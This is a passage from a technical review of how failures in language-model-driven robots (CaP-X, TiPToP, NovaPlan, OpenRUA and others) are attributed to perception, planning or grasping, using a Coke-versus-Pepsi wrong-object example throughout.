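To test such code, Liang and colleagues gave the language model written lists of block and bowl positions and asked 28 questions, such as which block was closest to the blue bowl. Answers in code were right 96% of the time, compared with 68% for step-by-step reasoning in words and 39% for direct answers. In simulated tabletop tests of 50 trials each, the robot succeeded 98% of the time when it had to take the block closest to a bowl and put it in a corner or at a side, but only 72% of the time when it had to take the block on a given side of the bowl. The second rate fell to 60% with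 colours and directions that the prompt's examples had not covered. The placing was the same and the scripted detector supplied the locations, so most of the difference probably comes from how the code handled the relation.

The detector can also return a box when the object is absent. If the Coke is gone, "coke can" is still on the engineers' list, and the best match for it in the image is now the Pepsi. Liang and colleagues gave their programs a function that checks whether an object is visible, but a program has to call it, and its accuracy depends on the detector's. Programs in a later system, CaP-X, take the highest-scoring mask and stop only if the detector returns none, so the robot would still reach for the Pepsi even if its score were low.

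A threshold can fix this case. If a real Coke usually scores about 0.8 and a lone Pepsi about 0.3, a cut-off of 0.5 makes the function return nothing, so the scores already contained the information needed to tell that the Coke was missing. When both cans are present and the Pepsi scores higher, no cut-off on that score will remove the Pepsi and keep the Coke. Substitution also gives a less satisfying result than before when the Coke is missing, because the correct value is "no Coke here", which stops the robot from taking the Pepsi but still leaves it without a Coke to fetch.

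### Counting errors by module

*VoxPoser* (2023) is an early attempt to count such errors by component. In this system, a language model writes code that builds a 3D map of where the gripper should go and what it should avoid, and a motion planner uses the map. The simulator could supply the true scene state and physics, so the researchers could separate three kinds of error. Perception errors came from the perception module, dynamics errors from the model that predicts how objects move, and specification errors from the module that tells the motion planner what to do, for example when the language model produced a wrong map.

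VoxPoser had the lowest specification error of the methods in the comparison. In the real-world experiments, most errors came from perception. The detector was sensitive to the initial poses of objects and less robust when finding parts of objects. These results from 2023 agree with what Liang and colleagues had noticed, but the categories are too broad for counting referent errors. Specification errors include both a map that leads to the Pepsi and a map that leads to the Coke along a bad path. Similarly, a perception error could be a box around the wrong can or a box slightly off the correct one.

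*VLABench* (2024), a benchmark for robots that follow language instructions, ran the substitution in the opposite direction. Its version of VoxPoser at first received the true labels of all the items. The researchers then added a module that worked from images. The module improved success on tasks that needed spatial perception, because it provided information that labels don't contain, but visual errors lowered overall performance. The net decline therefore understates how much those errors lowered performance.

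### What CaP-X changed

By 2026, language models wrote much better code. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of such robots' success came from the functions that engineers had prepared for them. They tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. Each model had 100 trials per task at each level. The model wrote a single program and got no second attempt at the following levels.

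| Level | Functions available | Source of object data | Usage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | high-level, such as "get object pose" | simulator's true state | no |
| S2 | high-level | cameras and detectors | no |
| S3 | low-level, such as "segment image" | cameras and detectors | yes |
| S4 | low-level | cameras and detectors | no |

Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. The step from S2 to S1 applies ground-truth substitution to all of perception, and Fu and colleagues introduced S1 to separate planning failures from visual ones. This step provides limited evidence about wrong-object errors because the seven tasks mostly involve a few plainly different things, such as a red cube and a green one. A detector has few chances to confuse them, so many of the failures that disappear at S1 are probably errors of position or grasp.

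Programs using the low-level functions at S3 and S4 crashed more often, but Fu and colleagues say this explains only part of the decline. At these levels, the model's own code has to segment the image, choose a mask, convert pixels to coordinates and plan the grasp. Given several attempts, a text description of changes in the scene and examples of how to use the functions, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than it had with high-level ones in a single attempt. The decline also seems to depend on the agent. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.0% on the seven tasks for a newer coding agent that writes its own perception code, against 68.3% for Fu and colleagues' best system.

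Changing the level of the functions also changes which part of the system an error is attributed to. Suppose the detector proposes masks for both cans and the software chooses the wrong one. At S2, engineers wrote the function that makes this choice, and a breakdown by module would record a perception error. At S3, the choice is a line in the language model's program, so the error belongs to the planner. Geometry errors can shift in the same way. When Fu and colleagues left out the functions that convert coordinates, the models almost always wrote their own and sometimes made mistakes. The verdict "the goal was right and perception was wrong" therefore depends partly on where the engineers put the boundary between planning and perception.

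CaP-X also reports an actual case like the Coke and Pepsi example. In a separate set of simulated tasks, the robot had to put groceries in a basket. When its program queried SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever matches a phrase, for the "alphabet soup can", the model often returned the tomato sauce can. The robot succeeded with the soup in one of 50 trials when the researchers had moved the objects around, and in two of 50 when they had changed the instruction. Bad grasps and collisions also contributed to failures in these tasks, so detection errors alone don't explain the low success rates. The phrase was specific and correct, so this is a detection error at the component level. Whether it was also a wrong goal in Shah and colleagues' sense depends on whether another phrase would have separated the cans, and Fu and colleagues do not report trying one. Their agent sometimes rewords a request,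 but in the example they show, it does so when the detector finds nothing. That kind of fallback would not start here, because the detector did find something.

The same difficulty affects training. Fu and colleagues improved a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding it at S1 for programs that completed the task. With real perception, the detector can make a correct program fail, and the reward would then count against the program.

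Before this training, the model also produced an error that looks on video like a confusion of objects. Told to put a red cube on a green one, the real robot sometimes went to the green cube first. A program from the untrained model, printed by Fu and colleagues, suggests why. It looks up both cubes under the right names and computes the correct spot above the green one, but it never picks up the red cube, so the gripper moves to the green cube empty and opens. No change to the detector would have added the missing grasp. The untrained model succeeded in 3 of 25 real trials, and the trained one in 19.

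## Household robots that fetch named objects

A household robot that fetches objects has to plan, drive to the right place, find the object and grasp it. When it returns with the wrong one, researchers usually want to blame a single step, but they choose that step in different ways and get different answers. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a detailed version of the first-error rule to 81 failures of one such robot.

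### The earliest error that stayed uncorrected

The robot worked in simulated kitchens on 20 tasks, such as arranging a bread basket or stacking bowls in a cabinet. The language model Kimi K3 issued one short instruction at a time based on the scene. A vision-language-action model (VLA) carried out each instruction, whether it involved driving or grasping.

The VLA succeeded in 80% of tests on single skills, but the whole robot completed only 19 of 100 episodes. Part of this gap is expected because the tasks had 2 to 15 steps, and each step added a chance of failure. But if every step had independently succeeded 80% of the time, the robot would have completed 41% of the episodes on average. Linking the steps together probably caused additional failures.

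For each of the 81 failures, Wang and colleagues looked for one cause:

1. They compared the expected result of each step with the recorded state and marked every mismatch as a possible error.
2. They checked the next three replanning attempts, each of which consists of a new decision by the planner, an action and a new observation. If the robot completed the affected step within those attempts, they dropped the error.
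3. If it did not, they looked through the rest of the episode and dropped any error that the robot corrected later.
4. Among the errors that remained and kept the robot from finishing, they blamed the earliest.

Suppose the gripper closes without catching the object, and the robot then drives to the table and opens the gripper there. Nothing arrives on the table, but the rule attributes the failure to the grasp rather than the placement. If the grasp failed because the robot had parked too far away and never moved closer, the rule attributes the failure to the parking position.

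Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the older model in Code as Policies, examined each failure three times and suggested labels. Human reviewers checked the suggestions against the recordings and the simulator's record of every object, which the robot could not use. Three reviewers separately labelled 30 of the failures and all agreed on 26. They evidently applied the rule in much the same way, but their agreement doesn't show that the rule finds the right cause.

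| Category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | 17 | 21% |
| Navigation and parking position | 21 | 26% |
| Manipulation | 43 | 53% |

These counts do not measure how often the robot took the wrong object. The closest figure is nine failures, or 11%, in which the robot had the wrong target or container for placing an object. Those can be referent errors, because an instruction can refer to a place as well as an object. Wang and colleagues also tested how well reviewers agreed on more detailed labels, but none of the eleven labels tested covers picking up the wrong object.

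There is no perception category either. If Kimi K3 had written "pick up the Pepsi" when the user wanted a Coke, the failure would count as planning, even if the cause was a misread camera image. If it had written "pick up the Coke" and the VLA had grasped the Pepsi, the failure would probably count as manipulation, where Wang and colleagues also put errors in locating the target. The 21% for planning therefore does not estimate how often the robot had the wrong goal.

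### When a wrong output is still usable

*NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for a tabletop robot that copies movements from generated videos. A vision-language model (VLM) proposes an action in words and names the object to track. A video model then generates several clips of a human hand performing the action, and the VLM picks the most plausible clip. Other software outlines the object in the clip, tracks it in three dimensions and converts its motion into a path for the gripper. If tracking fails, the robot follows the motion of the generated hand instead.

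When an action fails, Fu, Nan and colleagues blame the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. If the depth estimate is so distorted that the tracker produces a useless path, for example, they blame the depth estimate. In ten trials on each of three tasks, they found these failure rates:

| Module | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3D object tracking | 20.0% |
| Depth estimation | 12.9% |
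| Hand calibration | 6.7% |
| Grasp selection and execution | 5.9% |
| Choice of video | 1.2% |
| Check after the action | 1.2% |
| Video generation, outlining of objects and hands, recovery planning | 0.0% |

These are separate failure rates for the modules, so they do not add up to 100%.

A confident wrong label can pass this test. Suppose the software has to outline the Coke but returns a sharp outline of the Pepsi. The tracker can follow that outline, the depth estimate is accurate, and the grasp planner finds a good grip. Every stage receives input it can use, and the robot lifts the Pepsi. The outline is the first wrong result under the ordinary first-error rule, but an investigator using NovaPlan's rule may find no fault until the check after the action, and then blame that check for missing the mistake.

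NovaPlan has some protection against this. Before the robot moves, the VLM checks whether the intended object moves in the clip. If the clip shows a hand lifting the Coke but the software has outlined the Pepsi, the outlined object stays still, and the VLM can reject the clip on that basis. But if the video model also confuses the Pepsi with the Coke, the hand lifts the outlined can and the motion looks right. The VLM could then catch the error only by recognising the brand.

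The zero for outlining comes from scenes with coloured blocks, matching containers and drawers. Stacking the wrong block would have been an easy mistake to spot, so there were probably few such errors to find. A kitchen with two similar cans would be a much harder test, where a zero under this rule would be less reassuring.

### Where a wrong object goes in the table

Researchers who build datasets of robot failures must choose failure categories in advance. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses two: planning errors, in which the robot breaks the task into the wrong steps, and execution errors, in which it does not complete a step. It lists "wrong object manipulated" under both. If a robot is asked for a Coke and takes a Pepsi, the mistake is a planning error when the written plan names the Pepsi and an execution error when the plan names the Coke. The scheme has no category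 for perception errors, although an engineer might well call either mistake one.

The way they create failures helps explain why. In simulation, they change the robot's action so that it handles a different object. For recordings of real robots, they keep the successful movement and change the instruction. A clip of a robot correctly picking up a spoon becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to ask for a fork. The robot didn't misread an image or choose a bad plan, so the example contains a mismatch between instruction and motion but no fault in the robot for an investigator to find.

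Such examples are still useful for training a model to notice mistakes. Pacaud and colleagues trained a VLM, also called Guardian, on nearly 31,000 examples. In their tests, it caught 85% of wrong-object errors in execution, where it could compare images from before and after the step. It caught only 63% of wrong-object errors in written plans, where it had to compare the plan with the instruction and one image of the scene.

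Pacaud and colleagues read Guardian's written explanations to determine whether each of its own mistakes began with a perception error, where it described the image wrongly, or a reasoning error, where it drew the wrong conclusion from a correct description. Between 68% and 93% of the mistakes began with perception errors, depending on the test set. This distinction was possible because Guardian writes a description of the image before it judges the outcome. A VLA that goes straight from an image to a motion produces no comparable description.

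*RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts every wrong-object error under task planning, a category it defines broadly enough to include a VLA that fails to connect the instruction to the right object. It counts an error as "wrong object" whenever the robot handles something other than the object in the instruction, regardless of the cause. A gripper that reaches the wrong position falls under a separate category, motion planning. If the software estimates the Coke's position ten centimetres too far to the right and the gripper closes on the Pepsi, the error fits the descriptions of both a wrong object and a wrong position.

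Now suppose that a detector labels the Pepsi "Coke" and everything else works. The user asked for a Coke, the plan says "Coke", and the robot brings the Pepsi. The same event would probably get these labels:

- A log of each component's output, read with the ordinary first-error rule, points to the detector.
- In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, the failure belongs to manipulation.
- Fu, Nan and colleagues might find no faulty stage before the final check.
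- Pacaud and colleagues would call it an execution error.
- Ye and colleagues would call it a planning error.

The plan in this case named the right drink, so "planning error" does not mean that the robot was trying to fetch the wrong one.

### Replacing the detector's output with the truth

Ground-truth substitution avoids some of these arguments because it tests what happens when one part works perfectly. An early household example is *HomeRobot* (2023), by Yenamandra and colleagues, a benchmark in which a robot moves a named object from one piece of furniture to another. The object can be of a kind that was absent from the robot's training.

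Yenamandra and colleagues ran their simulated robots both with Detic, a detector that can search for objects by name, and with the simulator's true record of which pixels belonged to which object. The robots did much better with the true record. Since the rest of the system stayed the same, the difference measures how much detection errors hurt performance. On a real robot, which has no such record, the baseline methods succeeded in about 20% of trials.

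Detic might miss the cup, give it a ragged outline that leads to a bad grasp, or label a bowl "cup". Replacing Detic's output with perfect segmentation fixes all three errors, so the improvement doesn't measure referent errors alone. To isolate those, an engineer could keep Detic's outlines and correct only their labels. Any further improvement from perfect segmentation would then come from detecting missed objects and outlining objects more accurately.

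The investigator also has to decide what counts as a component's correct output when an earlier component has already made a mistake. Suppose the user asks for a Diet Coke and the planner passes "coke can" to the detector. If the investigator supplies a box around the Diet Coke, the robot succeeds and the planner's mistake is hidden. A box around the ordinary Coke, which is correct for the phrase the detector received, leaves the mistake visible. When the aim is to assign blame to components, each component's correct output should therefore be defined by the input it actually received.

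Single reruns can also mislead, because a robot that fails once may succeed on the next attempt without any repair. To address this, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, hold one grasp fixed and run the rest of the task several times, changing only the random seed or adding small disturbances. They blame a failed run on the later planning or control if the robot usually succeeds with that grasp, and on the grasp if the robot usually fails and the object slips or drops. They discard unclear cases or divide the blame, and note that their categories "need not correspond to mutually exclusive physical causes".

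An investigator could hold a box fixed in the same way. If the robot brings a Pepsi in all ten runs with the box around the Pepsi, and a Coke in nine of ten runs with the box around the Coke, the original error was probably not due to chance.

### Failures in real homes

Researchers have mostly counted failures in real homes by hand. In *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) combined existing models into a robot that picked up named objects and dropped them elsewhere. The robot first scans the home and builds a searchable memory of where objects are. Given an object's name, it looks up a location, drives there, outlines the object in a new image and chooses a grasp. It succeeded in 58.5% of tasks in ten homes, and in 82.4% when the surroundings were tidier.

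The largest cause of failure, at 9.3%, was that the memory did not return the right object to drive to. Difficult grasp positions followed at 8.0% and hardware problems at 7.5%. The 9.3% is closer to a referent-error count than any figure in HomeRobot, but it does not separate confusion between two cans from a search that returns an empty shelf. It also excludes any wrong choice the robot makes when it looks for the object again at the shelf.

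*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2023) compared modular and end-to-end robots. The robots had to find a kind of object, such as a couch or a potted plant, in six homes they had never seen. The modular system used a detector to put labelled objects on a map, a trained policy to decide where to look next, and a conventional planner to drive. The end-to-end system used one network to turn camera images into movements.

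The modular and end-to-end systems did about equally well in simulation. In real homes, the modular system succeeded 90% of the time, while the end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23%. Gervet and colleagues attribute the fall to the difference between simulated and real images. In the modular system, that difference directly affected only the detector, since the policy that chose where to look received a labelled map instead of images.

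This explains the average well, but when the end-to-end robot drives past a couch, the reason is as unclear as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. With the modular robot, an investigator can check the map for a couch. Gervet and colleagues also found that robots failed for different reasons in simulation and in homes, so substitution in a simulator may not reveal which part is the main problem in a real kitchen.

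The success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues tested six end-to-end policies on new versions of their simulated kitchen tasks. Five succeeded in 2% to 14% of episodes, but the sixth, Xiaomi Robotics 1, reached 45%. Their own improved system, which combines a VLA with a separate planner and detector, reached 49%. A modular design therefore no longer guarantees a large lead, at least in simulation. People can still open the map and look for the couch, whichever robot succeeds more often.

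### When a better part makes the robot worse

Both attribution procedures can suggest that each failure belongs to one component and that repairing that component will remove the failure. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) questioned this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, a study of a system that captioned photographs. One component named the things in the picture, another wrote possible captions, and a third chose the best one.

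Nushi and colleagues object that errors in such a system are entangled. A later component can magnify an earlier mistake or cancel it, and may look poor only because it receives poor input. Improving one component can also make the final result worse, because the others may have adapted to its errors or happen to compensate for them. Nushi and colleagues had people correct a component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version and measured whether the captions improved, rather than trying to assign blame for each error.

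An invented example shows how this can happen with a referent. A kitchen has a red can of Coke and a silver can of Diet Coke. The planner wrongly shortens both names to "coke can". Given that phrase, the old detector wrongly picks the silver can three times out of four. Over a week, people ask for a Diet Coke 16 times and an ordinary Coke four times. An engineer then installs a new detector that always picks the red can for "coke can", which is correct for that phrase.

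| Result | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Diet Coke requests that succeed | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ordinary Coke requests that succeed | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All requests that succeed | 13 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Failures blamed on the planner | 4 | 16 |
| Failures blamed on the detector | 3 | 0 |

The better detector cuts the number of successful fetches from 13 to 4. The planner has not changed, but the first-error rule now attributes four times as many failures to it. Before the upgrade, the detector's mistakes cancelled the planner's in 12 fetches. The user got the right drink each time, but the logs contain the wrong target name and the wrong box for that name. A study that examined only failures would have missed these 12 fetches.

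The engineer should keep the new detector, since it needs only a planner that preserves the word "Diet". But someone who judged the upgrade by the number of satisfied users would reject it. Blame counts from the old system make the planner and the detector look about equally bad, at four failures to three, and don't show that repairing the detector alone would ruin the robot's performance.

Wang and colleagues measured how repairs changed a robot's failures. They left the VLA unchanged and added summaries of demonstration videos, a memory of earlier camera images, and ways to correct the robot's parking position and the gripper's aim. Successes rose from 19 to 47 in the same 100 episodes. Planning failures fell from 17 to 1 and navigation failures from 21 to 5, but manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47.

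Part of that rise came from robots getting further before they failed. Of the 38 episodes that had originally failed in planning or navigation, 12 now failed in manipulation. The first-error rule had counted only the planning or navigation mistake, which left open whether the robot could have completed the rest of the task. Wang and colleagues point out that the new counts also don't show whether the arm had become better or worse at manipulation.

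Two of the original 19 successes became failures. At each of the four additions, two to four episodes changed from success to failure. This fits the warning that a repair can do harm, but some of these changes may be chance, because planners and policies can behave differently from one run to the next.

The last two aids can also introduce wrong-object errors. To correct the parking position or the gripper's aim, a detector called Grounding DINO searches the camera image for an object matching the target's name. If it picks the Pepsi when the instruction says "Coke", the correction can move the gripper up to 30 centimetres towards the wrong can. A robot that was about to grasp the right can slightly off-centre could then make a well-centred grasp of the wrong one.

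The repairs also provide a rough check on the original labels. Across the four repairs, 40 episodes changed from failure to success. In 29 of them, the repair addressed the category that Wang and colleagues had blamed just before making it. The other 11 had been blamed on a different category. For example, correcting the parking position rescued four episodes that they had blamed on manipulation.

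## TiPToP and a vision-language-action model on the same tasks

A VLA controlled all the movements of Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a tabletop robot that needs no demonstrations. It combines existing vision models with a planner that calculates the whole movement in advance. They compared it with π0.5-DROID, a VLA trained partly on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same kind of robot. They also traced 55 of TiPToP's failures to specific parts of the system.

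### From a photograph to a motion plan

One example is the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table holds two trays, two packets of Lance peanut butter crackers, similar snacks such as Goldfish and Cheez-Its, and a can of Sprite that blocks every grasp on the left-hand packet. A camera on the robot's wrist takes two photographs from slightly different positions, and all later steps depend on them.

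Two sets of calculations then run in parallel, the first of which deals with shapes. A model called FoundationStereo estimates the distance to each pixel, which the software turns into a cloud of 3D points. Another model, M2T2, proposes grasps across the whole scene without identifying the objects. Here it found grasps on the trays, the can and one of the two packets. For objects without a proposed grasp, the planner tries simple grasps from above.

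The second set deals with names. The software sends a photograph and the instruction to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM from Google. In a single reply, Gemini returns labelled boxes for the objects and a goal in a small formal language. The language has one relation, On(a, b), meaning object a should end up on b. For the crackers, TiPToP's *System Implementation Details* gives a two-part goal, with the right-hand packet on the right-hand tray and the left-hand packet on the left-hand tray.

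A fourth model, SAM 2, marks the pixels that belong to the object in each box. The software collects the 3D points behind those pixels, wraps them in a simple solid shape and assigns each proposed grasp to the nearest object. Binding therefore continues after Gemini has produced its output. If the mask for the crackers included part of the Sprite can, the software could assign one of the can's grasps to the crackers, even though the box and the goal were right.

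The planner, cuTAMP, lists sequences of picks and placements that would reach the goal and looks for one that is physically possible. It tries 256 candidate solutions for each sequence. Two sequences that didn't move the can had no workable solutions. A longer one that did move it had 28, and the fifth of these led to a complete path for the arm. The robot follows that path without looking again.

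According to TiPToP's *Command Reference*, an engineer can reopen a saved run and inspect these results:

| Saved result | What an engineer can check |
|---|---|
| Photograph | whether the crackers were in view |
| Distances and 3D points | where the software located them |
| Labelled boxes | which packets have the label "peanut butter crackers" |
| Masks | which pixels the software counted as each packet |
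| Grasps | which object the software assigned each grasp to |
| Plan | which object the arm should move, and where |

SayCan's arm policy used new camera images of the counter, so it could pick a different can from the one in the plan. TiPToP fixes the target before the arm moves, so only an accident can change it afterwards. If an engineer moved a bounding box from one packet to another and reran the later steps, the mask, grasp and motion would change to match. TiPToP's *Getting Started* also describes a mode that plans without executing, which lets an operator notice a wrong target before the robot touches it.

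### The comparison on 28 scenes

Shen and colleagues chose scenes that both systems seemed able to handle. They ran five trials per real scene and ten per simulated one, for a total of 165 trials per system. TiPToP succeeded in 98 trials (59%) and π0.5-DROID in 55 (33%).

| Kind of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: one object to move, no distractors | 22/40 | 27/40 |
| Distractor: other objects on the table | 27/45 | 12/45 |
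| Semantic: indirect descriptions, such as "the largest toy" | 26/40 | 10/40 |
| Multi-step | 23/40 | 6/40 |

A University of Pennsylvania team that did not help develop TiPToP ran 75 of the real-world trials for each system. TiPToP succeeded in 42 of them and the vision-language-action model in 27. In the 40 trials that its developers ran, TiPToP succeeded 28 times and the vision-language-action model 9 times. The two groups used different scenes, so the larger gap in the developers' trials isn't evidence of bias, but the Pennsylvania results are safer to rely on.

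π0.5-DROID did better in six scenes. It put the red cubes on a plate in 5 of 5 trials, against 1 of 5 for TiPToP, and a banana on the plate of similar colour in 4 of 5, against 1 of 5. Shen and colleagues give physical reasons for TiPToP's failures. The cubes often slipped out of the gripper, and the simple solid shape was a poor fit for a curved banana. π0.5-DROID receives new images as it moves, so it can try again after a failed grasp.

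The TiPToP paper attributes the system's advantage in the distractor and semantic scenes to its explicit goal, and says that π0.5-DROID "has no mechanism to reason about" expressions such as "matching plate". The claim looks too strong given the banana result, because that task also required matching colours. But there were only five trials, and if there were just two plates, a robot choosing at random would get at least four out of five right 19% of the time.

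### Wrong objects behind the scores

The success rates don't show how often a robot chose the wrong object or place, but the scoring rules in the appendix make it possible to recover some of those cases. In one scene, the robot had to put Turkish figs on a plate. Each fig on the plate earned 50 points, and each cashew cost 20. TiPToP averaged 64 points over five trials, which makes 320 in total. The smallest number of cashews that gives this total is four:

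8 × 50 − 4 × 20 = 320

If the evaluators applied the rules as written, TiPToP therefore put at least four cashews on the plate. The same kind of arithmetic gives these minimums for other scenes:

| Task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Figs onto the plate | 4 cashews | 2 cashews |
| Cashews onto the plate | 1 fig | 2 figs |
| Coffee capsules onto the plate | 0 | 3 other objects |
| Red cubes onto the plate | 0 | another object in 2 trials |
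| Toy onto the plate of similar colour | 0 | wrong plate in 2 trials |
| Banana into the box | 0 | wrong box in 3 trials |

The true numbers could be higher, so the table can't show which system confused objects more often. It does show that TiPToP made such errors despite having an explicit goal. These errors can also occur in successful trials. π0.5-DROID succeeded with the red cubes every time, but in two of those trials it also put something else on the plate.

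Counting the three wrong boxes as errors depends on the evaluators' judgement. The instruction was "pick up the banana and put it in the box", and there was more than one box. The evaluators wanted the one that already contained fruit, because they were testing for common sense. Someone who considers the request ambiguous might not count any of the three as errors.

TiPToP's *Full Results* has a short note on each trial in the eight scenes that the developers ran. In one scene, the robot had to put crackers on a tray, with a strawberry and a medicine box nearby as distractors. π0.5-DROID once put both distractors in the tray before the crackers, and the trial still counted as a full success because this scene had no penalty for distractors. When π0.5-DROID had to put marbles in a cup, it once dropped in a much bigger ball.

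The distractor results are nevertheless a poor measure of how often π0.5-DROID confused objects. When the task was to find peanut butter crackers in heavy clutter, TiPToP succeeded in all five trials and π0.5-DROID failed all five, but the notes contain no report of π0.5-DROID picking up the wrong snack. In two trials it picked up the crackers but did not get them onto the tray, once dropping them on some popcorn. In two others it did nothing, and in the fifth it did not pick up the crackers.

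TiPToP also picked up wrong objects in the developers' trials. It once took a beaker instead of a cable, which the developers attribute to a "Gemini vision issue". In another trial, the fault was in the grasp. TiPToP got a bad grip on an obstacle it was trying to clear away, and then accidentally picked up a different object.

### Tracing 55 failures

The developers ran another 173 trials on their own robot, using tasks outside the comparison. They judged success manually and used logs and visualizations to trace each of the 55 failures to one root cause.

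| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | 56% |
| Scene completion (wrong estimates of object shapes) | 13 | 24% |
| VLM | 6 | 11% |
| Planner | 5 | 9% |

Grasping was clearly the biggest problem, but it is harder to say how many of the 55 were referent errors. Shen and colleagues define a VLM error as Gemini failing to detect an object or returning an incorrect box. A missed object may leave the robot with nothing to pick up, so some of the six VLM errors may not involve a wrong object.

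Other categories may contain wrong-object errors. TiPToP's *Evaluation Workflow* warns that the camera's calibration can drift, and that grasps consistently slightly off target can be a sign of this. If the drift were large enough, the software could choose the right object but locate it wrongly, and the gripper would close on the neighbouring packet. None of the four categories is meant for this error, and an engineer might well record it as a grasping failure.

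The choice of tasks also affects how easily the robot could take the wrong object. In 52 of the 173 trials, it had a single object to put in a container and no distractors, so it could hardly take the wrong one. In another 50, it had to find the smallest object in a cluttered scene. If Gemini drew an accurate box around every object but named the second-smallest in the goal, the definition of a VLM error would not cover the mistake, because Gemini would have missed no object and drawn no wrong box. Perhaps this never happened, or the developers counted it as a VLM error anyway.

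Shen and colleagues did not produce a matching breakdown for π0.5-DROID. Doing so would have been hard because the VLA outputs no box or goal for an engineer to check. We therefore cannot tell from these results whether TiPToP's 11% for VLM errors is better or worse than the VLA's equivalent figure.

### One reply for the boxes and the goal

In the kitchen pipeline described at the start, a language model read the request and a detector found the objects. TiPToP gives both jobs to Gemini in the same query. The prompt, which Shen and colleagues print in full, also makes the two jobs depend on each other:

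- Gemini should name objects in a way that is relevant to the task. If the task involves a red apple, the label must include "red".
- It should leave out objects that are irrelevant to the task.
- It must write the goal using the labels it gave to the boxes.

Suppose the robot serves Cheez-Its instead of peanut butter crackers. Gemini may have labelled the Cheez-It packet "peanut_butter_crackers" and used that label in the goal. The goal then looks right given the wrong label, so the first-error rule assigns the error to perception. Or Gemini may have correctly labelled the packet "cheez_it_crackers" and written a goal that puts it on the tray, which makes the goal the first error. But the same mistake, that Cheez-Its contain peanut butter, could lead to either reply, because the prompt encourages Gemini to fit its labels to the task.

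Misreading a request can also look like failing to detect an object. If Gemini interpreted the instruction as a request for cheese crackers, it might leave out the Lance packets as irrelevant. An engineer who found no box around the correct target could reasonably record a detection failure.

The developers suggest making detection more reliable by combining several models or by checking the boxes against the 3D points. The second check could catch a box around empty space, but a box around the wrong snack would pass because it contains a real object.

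To find out whether Gemini misread the request or misidentified the object, an engineer can ask it more questions about the saved photograph. TiPToP has a command that reruns a saved observation without the robot, optionally with a new instruction. The command has no option for supplying boxes, so some of the following tests would require changing the code, which is open source.

1. Repeat the original query several times. If Gemini usually gets it right, the error was at least partly due to chance.
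2. Supply correct boxes with correct names, and ask only for the goal. If Gemini still chooses the Cheez-Its, it has probably misread the request.
3. If the goal is now right, replace the names with numbers and ask again. Gemini then has to recognise the objects itself, so a failure at this point suggests misidentification.
4. Ask for labelled boxes without giving an instruction. If the labels are right this time, the instruction probably affected how Gemini labelled the objects in the original query.

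The choice of names matters in the second test because "peanut butter crackers" only requires Gemini to match the words in the instruction, while "Lance crackers" also requires it to connect the brand with what the packets contain. Shen and colleagues note that the task requires cultural as well as visual knowledge. A model could interpret the request and read the brand name correctly but fail to connect Lance with peanut butter crackers. Calling that error a wrong goal or a misperception would be misleading.

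The tests also use different prompts from the one that failed. Gemini might do each job well separately but make mistakes when doing both at once. In that case, the best repair may be to split the query in two, which would also give engineers a separate goal to inspect.

For some instructions, splitting the query would not separate the goal from perception. In one example from the prompt, the robot has to throw away the trash from a table that holds an empty chips packet, an empty soda can, a full bottle of soda and several full candy bars. Only the packet and the can should go in the bin, and a model could not list them from the instruction without the photograph. If Gemini included the full bottle, it might have mistaken the bottle for an empty one, or it might count full bottles as trash. The engineer could ask it whether the bottle is full. A correct answer would suggest that Gemini had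 recognised the full bottle but misinterpreted the instruction.

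## Coding agents that write their own perception

In TiPToP, Gemini's reply contained boxes and a goal, which an engineer could read before the arm moved. The coding agents that researchers connected to robots in 2026 do not have to produce either. A coding agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and tries again. On a robot, the model looks at the camera images, writes the code that measures them, chooses where the gripper should go and checks whether it has finished. Code as Policies had a fixed boundary between the program and the detector, but a coding agent can divide the work differently in every attempt.

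### From a picture to coordinates

OpenRUA, the system Chu and colleagues used to reach 99.0% on the CaP-X tasks, has no built-in object detector or grasping function. The agent gets a terminal on the robot's computer, documentation and six small example programs. It reaches the cameras and motors through ROS 2, software that many robots use to pass sensor data and commands between their parts. In the main experiments, the agent was Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 5, and all the robots were simulated.

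One task was to fit a nut over a peg. In an episode that Chu and colleagues describe in detail, the agent took these steps:

1. It saved an overhead photograph and the matching depth readings, and found the nut and two pegs by looking at the photograph.
2. It wrote a program that kept only the pixels within a certain range of heights, grouped neighbouring ones and printed the position of each group.
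3. It enlarged the part of the photograph around the nut and drew a grid over it to see which way the handle pointed.
4. It repeated the measurement with a second camera before moving the arm.
5. After closing the gripper, it compared the gap between the fingers, 30.35 mm, with the width it had measured for the handle, 30.4 mm.

The program in the second step turns pixels into distances with a standard formula:

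sideways distance = (pixel − image centre) × depth / focal length

The focal length was about 579 pixels, so at a depth of 1.16 metres, a point 100 pixels from the image centre is 20 cm to the side.

The program prints positions without names. The agent looks at the photograph to decide which position is the "nut", and no separate component outputs that choice. If a Coke and a Pepsi stood ten centimetres apart at the same depth, about 50 pixels would separate them, and the same correct program would locate either can equally well.

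The arm usually goes where these programs indicate. The agent's own code had calculated the coordinates for 90% to 94% of the commands that sent the gripper to a position, depending on the benchmark. A reader can therefore usually tell from the log where the agent sent the arm and which measurement the target came from, but it is harder to tell why the agent thought the nut was there.

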